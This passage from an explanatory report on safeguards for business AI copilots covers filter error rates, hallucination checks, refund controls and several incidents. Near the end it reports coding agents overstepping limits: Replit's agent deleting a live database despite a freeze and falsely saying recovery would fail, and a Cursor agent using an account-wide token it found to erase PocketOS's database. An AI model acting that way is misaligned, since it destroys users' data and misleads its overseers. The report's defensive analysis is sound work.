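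Filter performance also varies by language. Tasawong and colleagues compared English texts with versions in seven Southeast Asian languages, using a 100-point measure that covers all possible thresholds. On general prompts, Microsoft's Azure filter fell from 80.0 in English to 74.5 in the Southeast Asian languages, Google's from 79.1 to 72.5 and OpenAI's from 88.0 to 78.3. The filters did worst on Tamil and Burmese. But 17 of the 18 filters that Wu and colleagues tested did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones.

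Translating everything into English would not remove the problem, because the filters' scores dropped by about 36 points even in English when a request involved a local taboo. A retailer with customers in Thailand would need test messages written by people who know the country.

### Stricter filters and slower filters

The trade-off between misses and false alarms also appears when different models judge the same texts. Hu tested 13 models on seven datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones. One statement it missed, that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, contains no slur. Both are small general models from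 before 2026. A newer one, GPT-5.4 mini, missed 19% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

Hu also tested four models built for filtering. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a company that installs it without reading the policy may believe it is protected against harms the filter doesn't cover.

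Kumar and colleagues found similar contrasts among commercial services, which they scored from 0 to 1 with a version of F1. Azure's filter scored 1.000 on three of five sets of harmless prompts but 0.010 on one set of harmful requests. Amazon Bedrock scored 0.922 on those harmful requests but only 0.112 on one set of ordinary prompts, which means it flagged most of them. Other settings might have given either service a better balance.

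Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the conflict between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. When four general models reasoned this way before judging, all four did better on the same set of harmful requests but worse on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Reasoning also takes time. The purpose-built filters took 0.04 to 3.7 seconds per check. General models took 0.4 to 2.2 seconds with the short instructions and 1.8 to 8.9 seconds with reasoning. A customer may not notice 0.04 seconds, but a filter that takes 3.7 seconds adds more than a minute to a task with 20 checks. A company that needs several filters can run them at the same time, as IBM does, and wait only for the slowest.

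Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails. The fastest filter in their comparison is Enkrypt's own, and its commercial service also does well, which is a reason to distrust the ranking. But Hu's results support the trade-off, and Azure's filter, at 0.07 seconds, was nearly as fast as Enkrypt's.

### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Test sets often contain as many harmful texts as harmless ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, only 2% were harmful, and the share in a company's daily traffic may be even smaller. Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and uses a filter with the rates that Faulkner and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard, 7% false positives and 46% false negatives.

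- Of the 100 harmful messages, the filter flags 54 and misses 46.
- Of the 99,900 harmless messages, it flags 6,993.

Staff who open the 7,047 flagged messages will find a harmful one about once in every 130. In general, if π is the share of messages that are harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

π × (1 − FN) / [π × (1 − FN) + (1 − π) × FP],

where FN and FP are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Here the result is 0.8%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 7% to about 0.05%. Catching more of the harmful messages would help much less: even a filter that caught all 100 would still raise 6,993 false alarms.

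This filter prevents 54 harms but raises 6,993 false alarms, so it is worth having only if preventing one harm justifies about 130 false alarms. That may well be true for threats of violence, but it almost certainly isn't for mildly rude messages. In Hu's comparison, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest expected loss when 5% or less of the items were harmful. It missed more than half of the harmful items but raised the fewest false alarms.

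IBM's self-harm classifier shows the same effect in real use. On its test data, 96% of its alarms were correct, but only 30% to 38% were correct when DeLuca and colleagues ran it on contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers submit training examples for language models. This happened even though the false-positive rate fell from 2% to between 0.2% and 0.3% and the classifier missed no cases, because almost none of the contributions were about self-harm.

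This case also shows that a filter's error rate at work can differ from its error rate on a benchmark. The false-positive rate improved roughly tenfold for IBM, but it could get worse for a personnel department, whose ordinary documents describe harassment complaints, or for a pharmacy, where questions about overdoses are routine.

### Measuring errors on live traffic

Privacy rules can prevent a company from checking a filter's decisions on the company's own messages. Faulkner and colleagues describe services whose contracts or data-handling promises bar staff from reading what users type. Stricter arrangements also bar other software from reading it. The operator can then count how many messages the filter blocked but cannot find out how many of those blocks were right.

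They tried to fill this gap with another model that estimates whether each of a filter's decisions was correct. It learned from labelled examples in 12 of the datasets, then assessed decisions on the thirteenth, which stood in for unseen live traffic. Given ten examples, GPT-5.4 was right about 76% to 84% of the filters' decisions. Assuming the filter was always correct would have been right 58% to 69% of the time.

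Smaller models, which could also supply probabilities, sorted decisions into more and less reliable ones. With the best of these models, an operator who tolerated errors in 10% of accepted decisions could accept 24% to 36% of all decisions without further checks. The probabilities were too inaccurate to give an error rate for live traffic. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the text with a scrambled numerical fingerprint to imitate the strictest privacy rules.

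A retailer that is allowed to read its customers' messages is in a better position, though it will find false positives far more easily than misses. In the example above, the filter passes 92,953 messages, of which 46, about one in 2,000, are harmful. An employee who reads 500 passed messages will probably find none and may conclude that the filter misses nothing. The retailer can estimate misses more quickly by sending the filter a few hundred invented harmful messages, provided they resemble what customers write.

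### Would filters have stopped known incidents?

Benchmarks measure how well filters recognise harmful text collected or written for a test. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether filters would have caught chatbot failures that had already embarrassed a company. The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and other sources, and kept 68 for which they had all or much of the conversation. GPT-4o then drafted a corrected version of the chatbot's side of each conversation, and the researchers edited it.

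They attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical faults. Most of the failures were therefore inadvertent, which makes the collection more relevant here than a set of attacks. The most common problem was false or invented information, which occurred in more than a third of the incidents. The main harm was damage to reputation in almost nine out of ten cases. The company changed nothing after 69% of the incidents, patched the system after 19% and shut it down after 12%.

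The researchers ran ten moderation systems on all 136 conversations and added three general models as judges for comparison. The false-alarm percentages below are shares of the 68 corrected conversations, so they differ from the paper's "FPR" column, which divides false alarms by all alarms.

| System | Unsafe conversations caught (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
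| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| *Judge:* GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
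| *Judge:* Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| *Judge:* Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

Azure's filter would have caught about half of the incidents with one false alarm. LLM Guard caught three-quarters but also flagged half of the conversations that no longer contained a problem. Even a filter with no false alarms in this test could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 4%, because the test included only 68 harmless conversations. At that rate, the retailer's 100,000 messages would produce about 4,000 false alarms.

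The test favored filters that could not process a whole conversation. The researchers counted an unsafe conversation as caught if one of these filters flagged any message in it, including the user's, so a filter could get credit for flagging a rude question while missing the bad answer. On the corrected conversations, they gave these filters only the chatbot's messages, which left out users' questions that might have set off false alarms.

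The judges had advantages too. They read the conversation as a whole, and their instructions listed hazard categories that the researchers had derived from these same incidents. The most famous incidents may also have been in their training data. Their lead is still large enough to suggest that a judge with a detailed policy catches failures that a general-purpose filter misses, though the judge takes longer.

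Much of what the filters missed was inoffensive. For example, the retailer's copilot might write, "Good news, your kettle is covered for five years," when the warranty lasts two. A classifier for hate, violence or insults would find nothing to flag in that sentence. Software needs the warranty terms to find the error, so companies add a groundedness check.

A capable judge can recognise some false statements from its training, such as the RealHarm case in which Tay, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016, replied that the Holocaust "was made up". No judge could check a claim about the retailer's warranty without the document. Le Jeune and colleagues give two further reasons for the misses. Some problems appear only across several messages, and a general filter does not contain the company's own rules, such as which promises a copilot may make.

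The incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Most involve public chatbots, such as those of the delivery company DPD and a Chevrolet dealer, and they became known because users posted screenshots or journalists wrote about them. A copilot that misstates a holiday allowance to one employee rarely makes the news. The collection also covers only text conversations, so it leaves out wrong actions such as refunding the wrong customer.

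## How are false statements kept out of answers and documents?

Content filters miss polite but false statements, so companies need other checks. For example, a customer who bought a kettle 45 days ago might ask whether she can still return it for a refund. The policy allows 30 days, but the copilot drafts, "Yes, you have 60 days."

### Why a copilot can state the wrong policy

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Because many shops allow 60 days for returns, a model can write that a particular shop does when it doesn't, and the false sentence will read as smoothly as a true one. Researchers call this a hallucination.

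Retrieval helps because the model can take the number of days from the retailer's own policy instead of relying on what shops usually offer. But the search may miss the policy and retrieve something similar, such as the terms for business customers. It may find the 30-day rule without the sentence that excludes sale goods, a version the company replaced last year, or two documents that disagree. Even when given the right passage, the model can mistakenly use the 60 days from a neighbouring line about lost parcels.

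The wording of an answer gives little warning of these failures. *LatentAudit* (2026), which proposes detecting hallucinations from inside the model, describes a test set built from 400 well-supported answers per dataset. Each answer has variants in which the documents contradict it, cover a similar topic but come from the wrong source, or only partly support it. In the last case, the answer remains fluent despite the missing support.

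### How often models misstate a document they have been given

Two tests from late 2025 measure errors when the model has the right document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of long answers. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) from fields such as finance, retail and law, and instructed the model each time to use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then checked the answers. An answer failed if it contained even one unsupported claim, or if it was evasive and ignored what the user wanted.

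Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 74.2% of answers accurate, followed by GPT-5 (69.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%). By March 2026 the top score had risen only to GPT-5.2's 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

These scores may be too low, because the AI judges accepted fewer answers than human raters did when Cheng and colleagues compared them on 320 answers. Based on the published percentages, the raters accepted 252 answers (79%), Gemini accepted 245 (77%) and GPT-5 accepted 205 (64%), so the two judges averaged 70%. Google also built the test and supplied one of the judges, which makes the ranking less trustworthy than the general level of the scores.

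The second test comes from Vectara, which sells hallucination detection. A model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, about half of which are difficult texts such as technical manuals. It must use only the article and keep each summary to a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest error rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Most models made more errors on longer and harder articles. A retailer might therefore do better summarising policies with a small model than with the one that performs best on difficult reasoning.

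Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested, and some probably do better. Answering a question about returns is also much easier than writing a long report on a 24,000-word document. But in both tests, the models received the right text and instructions to use nothing else, which is more help than a copilot gets when its search fails.

### What approved sources and citations can prove

A company can restrict a copilot to approved sources in two ways. It can instruct the model to use only the retrieved text, though both tests showed that the model may not do so. It can also limit which files the search covers, and software can enforce that limit. The retailer might index only the policies that its legal team maintains and leave out old emails and draft announcements. This makes the copilot less likely to use a bad source, but it doesn't guarantee that any given answer is correct.

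Citations let a reader check the answer. Software can use fixed rules to confirm that the cited file is among those the search returned and that any quoted words appear in it. A person or another model still has to read the passage to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A customer asking about a faulty product is unlikely to do this, and a Canadian tribunal has held that customers need not double-check one part of a company's website against another.

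### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it does not consider requests after travel.

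Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, a few days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An employee had said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no indication that the employee discussed late applications. Moffatt applied on November 17, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the following months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link and gave no refund.

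The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

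Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information on it, "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

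The link did not excuse the airline either, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to compare the two. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. He rejected a defence based on the airline's contract terms because Air Canada had described the terms without producing them. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

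The decision has limited legal reach. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, adds that it leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the error may have come from an outdated scripted answer rather than text generated by a model. The source of the error did not affect the company's liability, because Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

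### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The answer Moffatt received contradicted the correct source, while a 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte cited some sources that did not exist.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a part of its welfare system, and the software behind it. According to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, the review cost 440,000 Australian dollars. The final report was dated July 4, 2025. On August 22, a journalist asked the department about references that a welfare academic had found suspicious.

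The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released correspondence that includes the enquiry. The report cited two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. She had confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either, and the report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist, the report also used Carney's work to support a recommendation about software architecture, although his article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

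Deloitte explained the errors in a September 2 letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. Before delivery, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's internal AI tool, for two publishing tasks: shortening a prepared summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. For the citations, staff gave the tools the complete source list, the draft citations and an instruction to follow a style guide. Deloitte said its staff were trained to check AI output against sources, and that a review had corrected some errors but missed others.

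The department had agreed to a different use of AI, for analysing software code. On September 8 it objected to Deloitte's statement that the department had been told the cause of the errors. It wrote that Deloitte had apologised at once but had never attributed the errors to AI. It also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of $97,587.11.

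HCAMag reports that Deloitte first described the problems as limited to footnotes and references. The corrected version of September 26 also revised the summary of the court case, which had contained errors. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The September 26 version needed further corrections, and the current version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) is dated February 3, 2026.

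A simple program could probably have prevented much of this. If the source list was accurate, the program could have compared each finished citation with it and flagged every title that was missing. This check would have caught the wrong title for Carney's article, but someone would have had to read the article to find the alleged misuse of his argument.

Correcting false references quickly matters because a model can repeat them. In *HalluHard*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, between 3% and 20% of incorrect references reappeared in later turns because the models built on their own earlier mistakes. A company that uses a copilot to revise a long document should therefore check the references after each major revision.

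### Checking an answer claim by claim

A groundedness check goes further than a citation lookup by testing whether the sources support the answer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which promotes a more elaborate system of its own, describes the usual method. Software splits the answer into separate claims and uses a judge model to check whether the retrieved text supports each one. If the overall score is too low, the copilot searches again or refuses to answer.

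Suppose the draft reads, "Yes, you have 60 days, and we pay the postage." The judge compares the two claims with the policy and finds support only for free postage, so the score is 0.5. A longer reply with nine correct details and the same wrong deadline would score 0.9 and might pass. The retailer would do better to hold any reply with an unsupported deadline or amount of money, whatever its score.

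Judges also make mistakes. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human raters, 68 of the 320 answers were ungrounded. GPT-5 caught 46 of them and wrongly rejected 69 of the other 252. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly rejected 42. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the raters more often than either model did, but it would have caught none of the ungrounded ones.

Suppose GPT-5 judged 1,000 of the retailer's drafts at those rates, and 50 of them contained an unsupported statement. It would catch about 34 of the 50, miss 16, and hold up about 260 good replies. It would probably make fewer mistakes in practice, because short replies to customers should be easier to judge than long reports. The retailer can check this by having staff label a few hundred of its own replies.

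Some specialised detectors raise fewer false alarms but miss most hallucinations. As of March 2026, Wizwand's benchmark-tracking page *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists five detectors tested on RAGTruth++, a collection of AI answers based on supplied documents, with hallucinations labelled.

| Detector | Hallucinated answers caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
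| RT4CHART | 71.8% | 84.5% |
| Vectara | 26.9% | 100% |
| Lettuce | 23.3% | 92.1% |
| MetaQA | 21.6% | 94.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 14.3% | 84.3% |

All five results have the same date, so they may come from the developers of the winning method. Vectara's low figure also casts doubt on the company's leaderboard. If the leaderboard's detector misses as many hallucinations as the one tested, the true hallucination rates are considerably higher than the published ones. But Wizwand does not give the version of the detector tested, and a different threshold would change the result.

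Automatic repair has the same weakness, since it only works on answers that a detector flags. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers that people had marked as hallucinated, so the system never tried to repair them. About one in five of the answers it sent for repair had no marked hallucination, so a rewrite could only leave them unchanged or make them worse.

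Even better detectors would depend on the accuracy of the source, because a groundedness check compares an answer with a document and cannot determine whether the document is true. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* warns that when retrieval returns a wrong passage that sounds confident, the judge and the model that wrote the answer may agree on a falsehood.

### Calculations and rules in software

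The orchestrator can answer some questions by calculation instead of relying on the language model's judgement. For example, if an order arrived 45 days ago and the refund limit is 30 days, the orchestrator can compare the delivery date with the stored limit before the model writes anything. The model then receives "not eligible for a refund" and only has to phrase it. For more certainty, the orchestrator can insert a fixed sentence with the date filled in.

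Code ensures that the calculation is correct, but not that the inputs are. If the model uses the order date instead of the delivery date, or picks the wrong one of two kettles, the result will be wrong. People make arithmetic mistakes too. In the Moffatt decision, the two tickets add up to $1,640.36, not the stated $1,630.36, and the components of the first reduced fare add up to $464.23, not $474.23. Together, these errors made the damages $20 too low.

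Many policies have too many conditions for a single comparison. The retailer might accept late returns of faulty goods, exclude opened food and give loyalty members extra time. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks turn such a policy into formal logic. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document and the service extracts rules and variables from it. A report then links each rule to the sentences it came from, so an expert on returns can check the rules without knowing logic.

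Suppose the rules make a customer eligible for a refund on the kettle within 30 days of delivery and ineligible after that. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models first independently translate the question and the draft reply into the policy's variables. Here they should produce a premise, days since delivery = 45, and a claim, eligible for a refund = true. A solver, which is ordinary mathematical software, then tests whether the claim can be true under the rules. It can't, so the result is INVALID, with the broken rule attached.

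If a customer's question didn't include a delivery date, the result would be SATISFIABLE, because the claim is true for some customers and false for others. The copilot could then ask for the date. A reply to a customer who received her kettle 20 days ago would be VALID.

Unlike the solver's step, the translation is not mathematically sound. AWS measures confidence in the translation by how many of the models agree, but they can all make the same mistake. AWS considers each variable's description the most important influence on accuracy. If the retailer describes a variable as "how long the customer has had it" without specifying days, the models may not convert "six weeks" to 42 days.

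A VALID result also covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, students may submit homework late if they have a doctor's note. The service could approve the claim of a student with a fake note, because no variable records whether a note is genuine. Similarly, the retailer's rules would pass an invented promise of free postage if they had no variable for postage.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of such checkers, argues that they are worth the extra work because a sound solver can certify that a claim is correct, while a learned judge can only make correctness probable. The guarantee covers only the logic of the translated claim, so the retailer still has to test whether the translation matches the original wording. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, instead puts the formal rules into the model's instructions as guidance. They may improve the answer, but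 the model can ignore them like any other instruction.

Amazon's service supports only US English and accepts source documents of up to 50,000 characters. It can't start checking until the reply is complete, so the customer can't watch the text appear. It also doesn't block replies, so the retailer's own software has to read the result and decide whether to hold the reply or send the model the rule it broke and ask for a new draft.

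### Declining to answer

When a check fails or the search finds nothing useful, the copilot can say that it doesn't know and pass the question to an employee. In a separate test by Cheng and colleagues, models answered difficult questions using a search engine. Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-4.1 gave almost the same share of correct answers, 65.0% and 64.6%. But Claude declined 26.9% of the questions and GPT-4.1 only 3.7%, so Claude answered about 8% of the questions incorrectly and GPT-4.1 about 32%.

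For questions about returns, the more cautious model is preferable, because an employee can answer a declined question the same day, while a wrong promise may lead to a refund or a complaint. Caution matters less for a copilot that suggests names for a newsletter. Refusals can also make a copilot look accurate even when it is not very useful. Vectara, for instance, excludes declined summaries from its hallucination rate and publishes the share of articles summarized alongside it.

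A copilot can decline to answer only when something indicates that the answer may be wrong. If the search returns a clear, official-looking policy with the wrong number in it, nothing prompts the model to decline or the groundedness check to flag the answer.

### When an old policy is still in the index

Suppose the retailer shortened its returns period from 60 days to 30 in the spring and published a new file, but nobody removed the old one. The search now returns the old file, and the copilot accurately repeats the 60-day period in it. The table compares this with a case in which the copilot is given the new policy but reports it incorrectly.

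| Check | The copilot misreads the new policy | The search returns the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sources only | No help, because the source was right | Helps only if the approved list excludes the old file |
| Citation | A reader who follows the link finds 30 days | The link leads to a file that confirms 60 days |
| Claim-by-claim check | Should catch the error, but may miss it | Passes the reply, because the source supports it |
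| Date check in ordinary code | Gives the right answer | Gives the right answer if someone has updated the stored limit |
| Logic check | Finds a contradiction if the translation is right | The same, if the rules come from the new policy |
| Declining to answer | Follows if another check raises an alarm | Follows only if the code or logic check raises one |

If the search returns both files, the groundedness check could pass or fail the answer, depending on which passage the judge uses. The retailer can set the judge to report disagreements between sources as well as unsupported claims, so that the copilot can at least decline to answer when the sources conflict.

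The code and the logic check can catch the old number because they hold a separate copy of the rule, but that copy can also go out of date. AWS has companies deploy a fixed version of their rules, so a new returns policy doesn't affect the check until somebody builds and deploys a new version. If the retailer updates its files but not the deployed rules, the logic check will pass the outdated promise of 60 days and flag the correct answer as wrong.

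One person should therefore be responsible for the returns policy everywhere it is stored: the document, the search index, the limit in the code and the logical rules. Deleting or archiving the old file is the most important step. After each change, that person can ask the copilot about a kettle delivered 45 days ago and check the answer and the file it cites.

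## How are copilots kept from taking damaging actions?

Once a copilot can send, pay, edit or delete, a check has to run before it acts, because reading its output afterwards comes too late. A retailer can hold back a false reply, but it may never recover a refund it has already paid. More companies will need such checks as vendors automate this kind of work. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division announced additions to its customer-service product on November 30.

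### The model proposes and ordinary software decides

In the kettle request, the model named the refund function and the orchestrator ran it. A company can put a check written in ordinary code between those two steps. The check uses only the proposed action and the company's records, so a fluent but mistaken justification from the model cannot change the result.

Raghav and colleagues write such a check as Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ). Here q is the request, including who is acting, what they want to do, to which record and in what circumstances. Π is the set of company policies, d is the decision, and Γ is the list of duties attached to it, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record. The duties matter because many business actions are acceptable only on a condition. For example, the retailer may allow a $240 refund only if a supervisor looks at the case first.

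In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) describe a working system they built into a company program for managing clients, tasks and invoices. Developers define in advance every action the model can choose. Each definition, or "contract", lists the values the action needs, who may use it, how to check the values and which function carries it out. The model chooses an action and fills in the values. The program then runs the action through the same functions it uses when employees click a button, so its existing checks still apply.

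### A short list of actions and a limited key

The retailer's copilot needs to look up orders, read policies, issue refunds and send replies. It doesn't need to change a customer's bank details or delete an account, so the orchestrator should offer no function for either. A general function such as "run any database command" would make this restriction pointless.

Sohail and Haider's program creates a separate list of actions for each user and leaves out any action whose permission check fails to run. An early version created the list only at the start of a session, so it missed later changes to the user's role. The program now updates the list whenever the user's role or workspace changes.

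In addition to the list, which restricts what the model can request from the orchestrator, credentials restrict what the software can do at all. A credential is a password or digital key, often called a token, that another system accepts as proof of permission. The copilot should have its own credential, which the payment system should accept for refunds but not for transfers to new accounts. Then a mistake in the orchestrator cannot turn a refund into some other payment. Keeping the copilot's credential separate from employees' credentials also lets the retailer shut off the copilot without locking out its staff.

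### The refund rule

Software next checks the values that the model has filled in. The amount must be a positive number, and the order must exist. These checks stop malformed requests but let a plausible wrong amount through, so the retailer adds limits based on its own records:

```
check_refund(customer, order, amount):
    left = order.price_paid - order.already_refunded

    if order.customer is not customer:      REFUSE
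    if amount <= 0 or amount > left:        REFUSE
    if amount > 100:                        ASK SUPERVISOR
    if refunded_today + amount > 2000:      ASK SUPERVISOR
    otherwise:                              ALLOW
```

In the website chat, the customer's identity comes from the login, not from the model. The software checks the rule line by line and stops at the first line that applies.

| Request | Amount proposed | Left to refund | Result |
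|---|---|---|---|
| A kettle arrived cracked | $60 | $60 | Allowed |
| A customer returns a coffee machine | $240 | $240 | Sent to a supervisor, because it exceeds $100 |
| The model misplaces the decimal point in a kettle refund | $6,000 | $60 | Refused, because it exceeds the sum left |

The line that checks the refund against the price paid has to come before the $100 limit. Otherwise, the $6,000 request would go to a supervisor, who might approve it by mistake. No supervisor should be able to approve a refund larger than the price paid, so the software refuses such a request outright.

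The rule also prevents duplicate refunds, a common accident with automated payments. Suppose the payment system pays the $60 but its confirmation gets lost, and the model sends the refund request again. Nothing is left to refund on the order, so the software refuses. This works only if the software updates the order in the same step as the payment. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the software could approve both because the order still shows $60 available.

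A limit on each refund does not stop a copilot from repeating the same mistake all day. With a limit of $100 per refund, forty wrong refunds of $90 would all go through, at a cost of $3,600. The daily limit stops automatic payments at $2,000, whatever caused the error. If the copilot normally refunds about $1,500 a day, this limit will rarely interrupt legitimate refunds.

### Previews and approval steps

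The request for a $240 refund now waits for a supervisor. The software shows her a preview with the customer's name, the order, the amount and the account that will receive the money. It should take these details from the values it will use to issue the refund, because a preview written by the model could show $24 when the request is for $240.

In Sohail and Haider's program, the user can approve the planned actions, remove one of them or cancel them all. The program ties the waiting actions to one conversation, so an approval in another conversation cannot release them. It also checks the user's permission again just before running an action.

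The retailer should rerun its whole refund rule at that point, because a colleague may have refunded the coffee machine while the request was waiting. If the model changes the amount, the supervisor has to approve the refund again. Unanswered requests should expire.

A preview can also come before a long task begins. Fortune (2026) describes a shopper who asks an agent to look for a shirt. Software turns the request into fixed limits, under which the agent can search for 15 minutes but can't buy anything or authorize another agent to buy. The shopper reviews and approves these limits before the agent starts. If the agent later does something unwanted, investigators can compare the limits with the shopper's original words to see whether the software misinterpreted the request.

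Approval makes the most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. If the retailer required it for every $60 refund, a supervisor might face hundreds of previews a day and stop reading them carefully.

### Logs and ways to undo an action

A log should record what the model proposed, the result of each check, who approved the action and what the software did. The software has to write these entries, because a model may report an action that never happened. Sohail and Haider's log gives every event in a task the same identifier. It also records how long each request waited for approval, which is useful because a supervisor who approves most refunds within two seconds is probably not checking them.

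A refund may involve the retailer, a courier and a payment company, each with its own log. Fortune proposes a reference number that travels with the task and appears in every company's records. It would contain no name or account number, so the companies could trace a mistake without spreading personal data further.

The log helps the retailer find a mistake, but staff also need a way to undo it. The software can save the old version of an edited address. It can also hide a deleted record for a few days before erasing it, which engineers call soft deletion. It can hold each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel a wrong one, although every customer then waits an hour longer. Emails are harder to undo, because the only dependable method is to delay sending them briefly so that staff can cancel them.

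### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and running programs, deleted a live database during a test by Jason Lemkin. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

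Lemkin had placed the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. Neither measure stopped the deletion. The freeze was evidently an instruction to the model rather than a lock in the database, which would have rejected the command.

The most important missing control was the separation of the development and live databases. If they had been separate and the agent had no credentials for the live one, it could have destroyed only test data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit then introduced this separation, at first as a beta feature. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent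 without risking the live program.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but he recovered the data himself. SaaStr attributes the error partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal backup documentation. After an accident, a company should therefore check its recovery options in the provider's manual or with the provider's staff. According to its manual, Replit now lets customers restore a live database to a chosen moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

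### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Euronews (2026) identifies the agent as Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and says it was doing a routine task when it tried to "fix" a problem by erasing the data.

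In the hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. The agent used the account-wide token to send a delete command directly to Railway's API, the interface for other software.

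Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a database's storage, but only if they deleted it on the website. The same command through the programming interface took effect at once. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway eventually recovered the data.

Railway had some warning of this gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer asks for help after losing data through the same command on April 13. An employee replies that the deletion is permanent and that the 48-hour window covers only the website. The reply matched Railway's documentation, but a warning there does little to stop an agent that already has a valid token.

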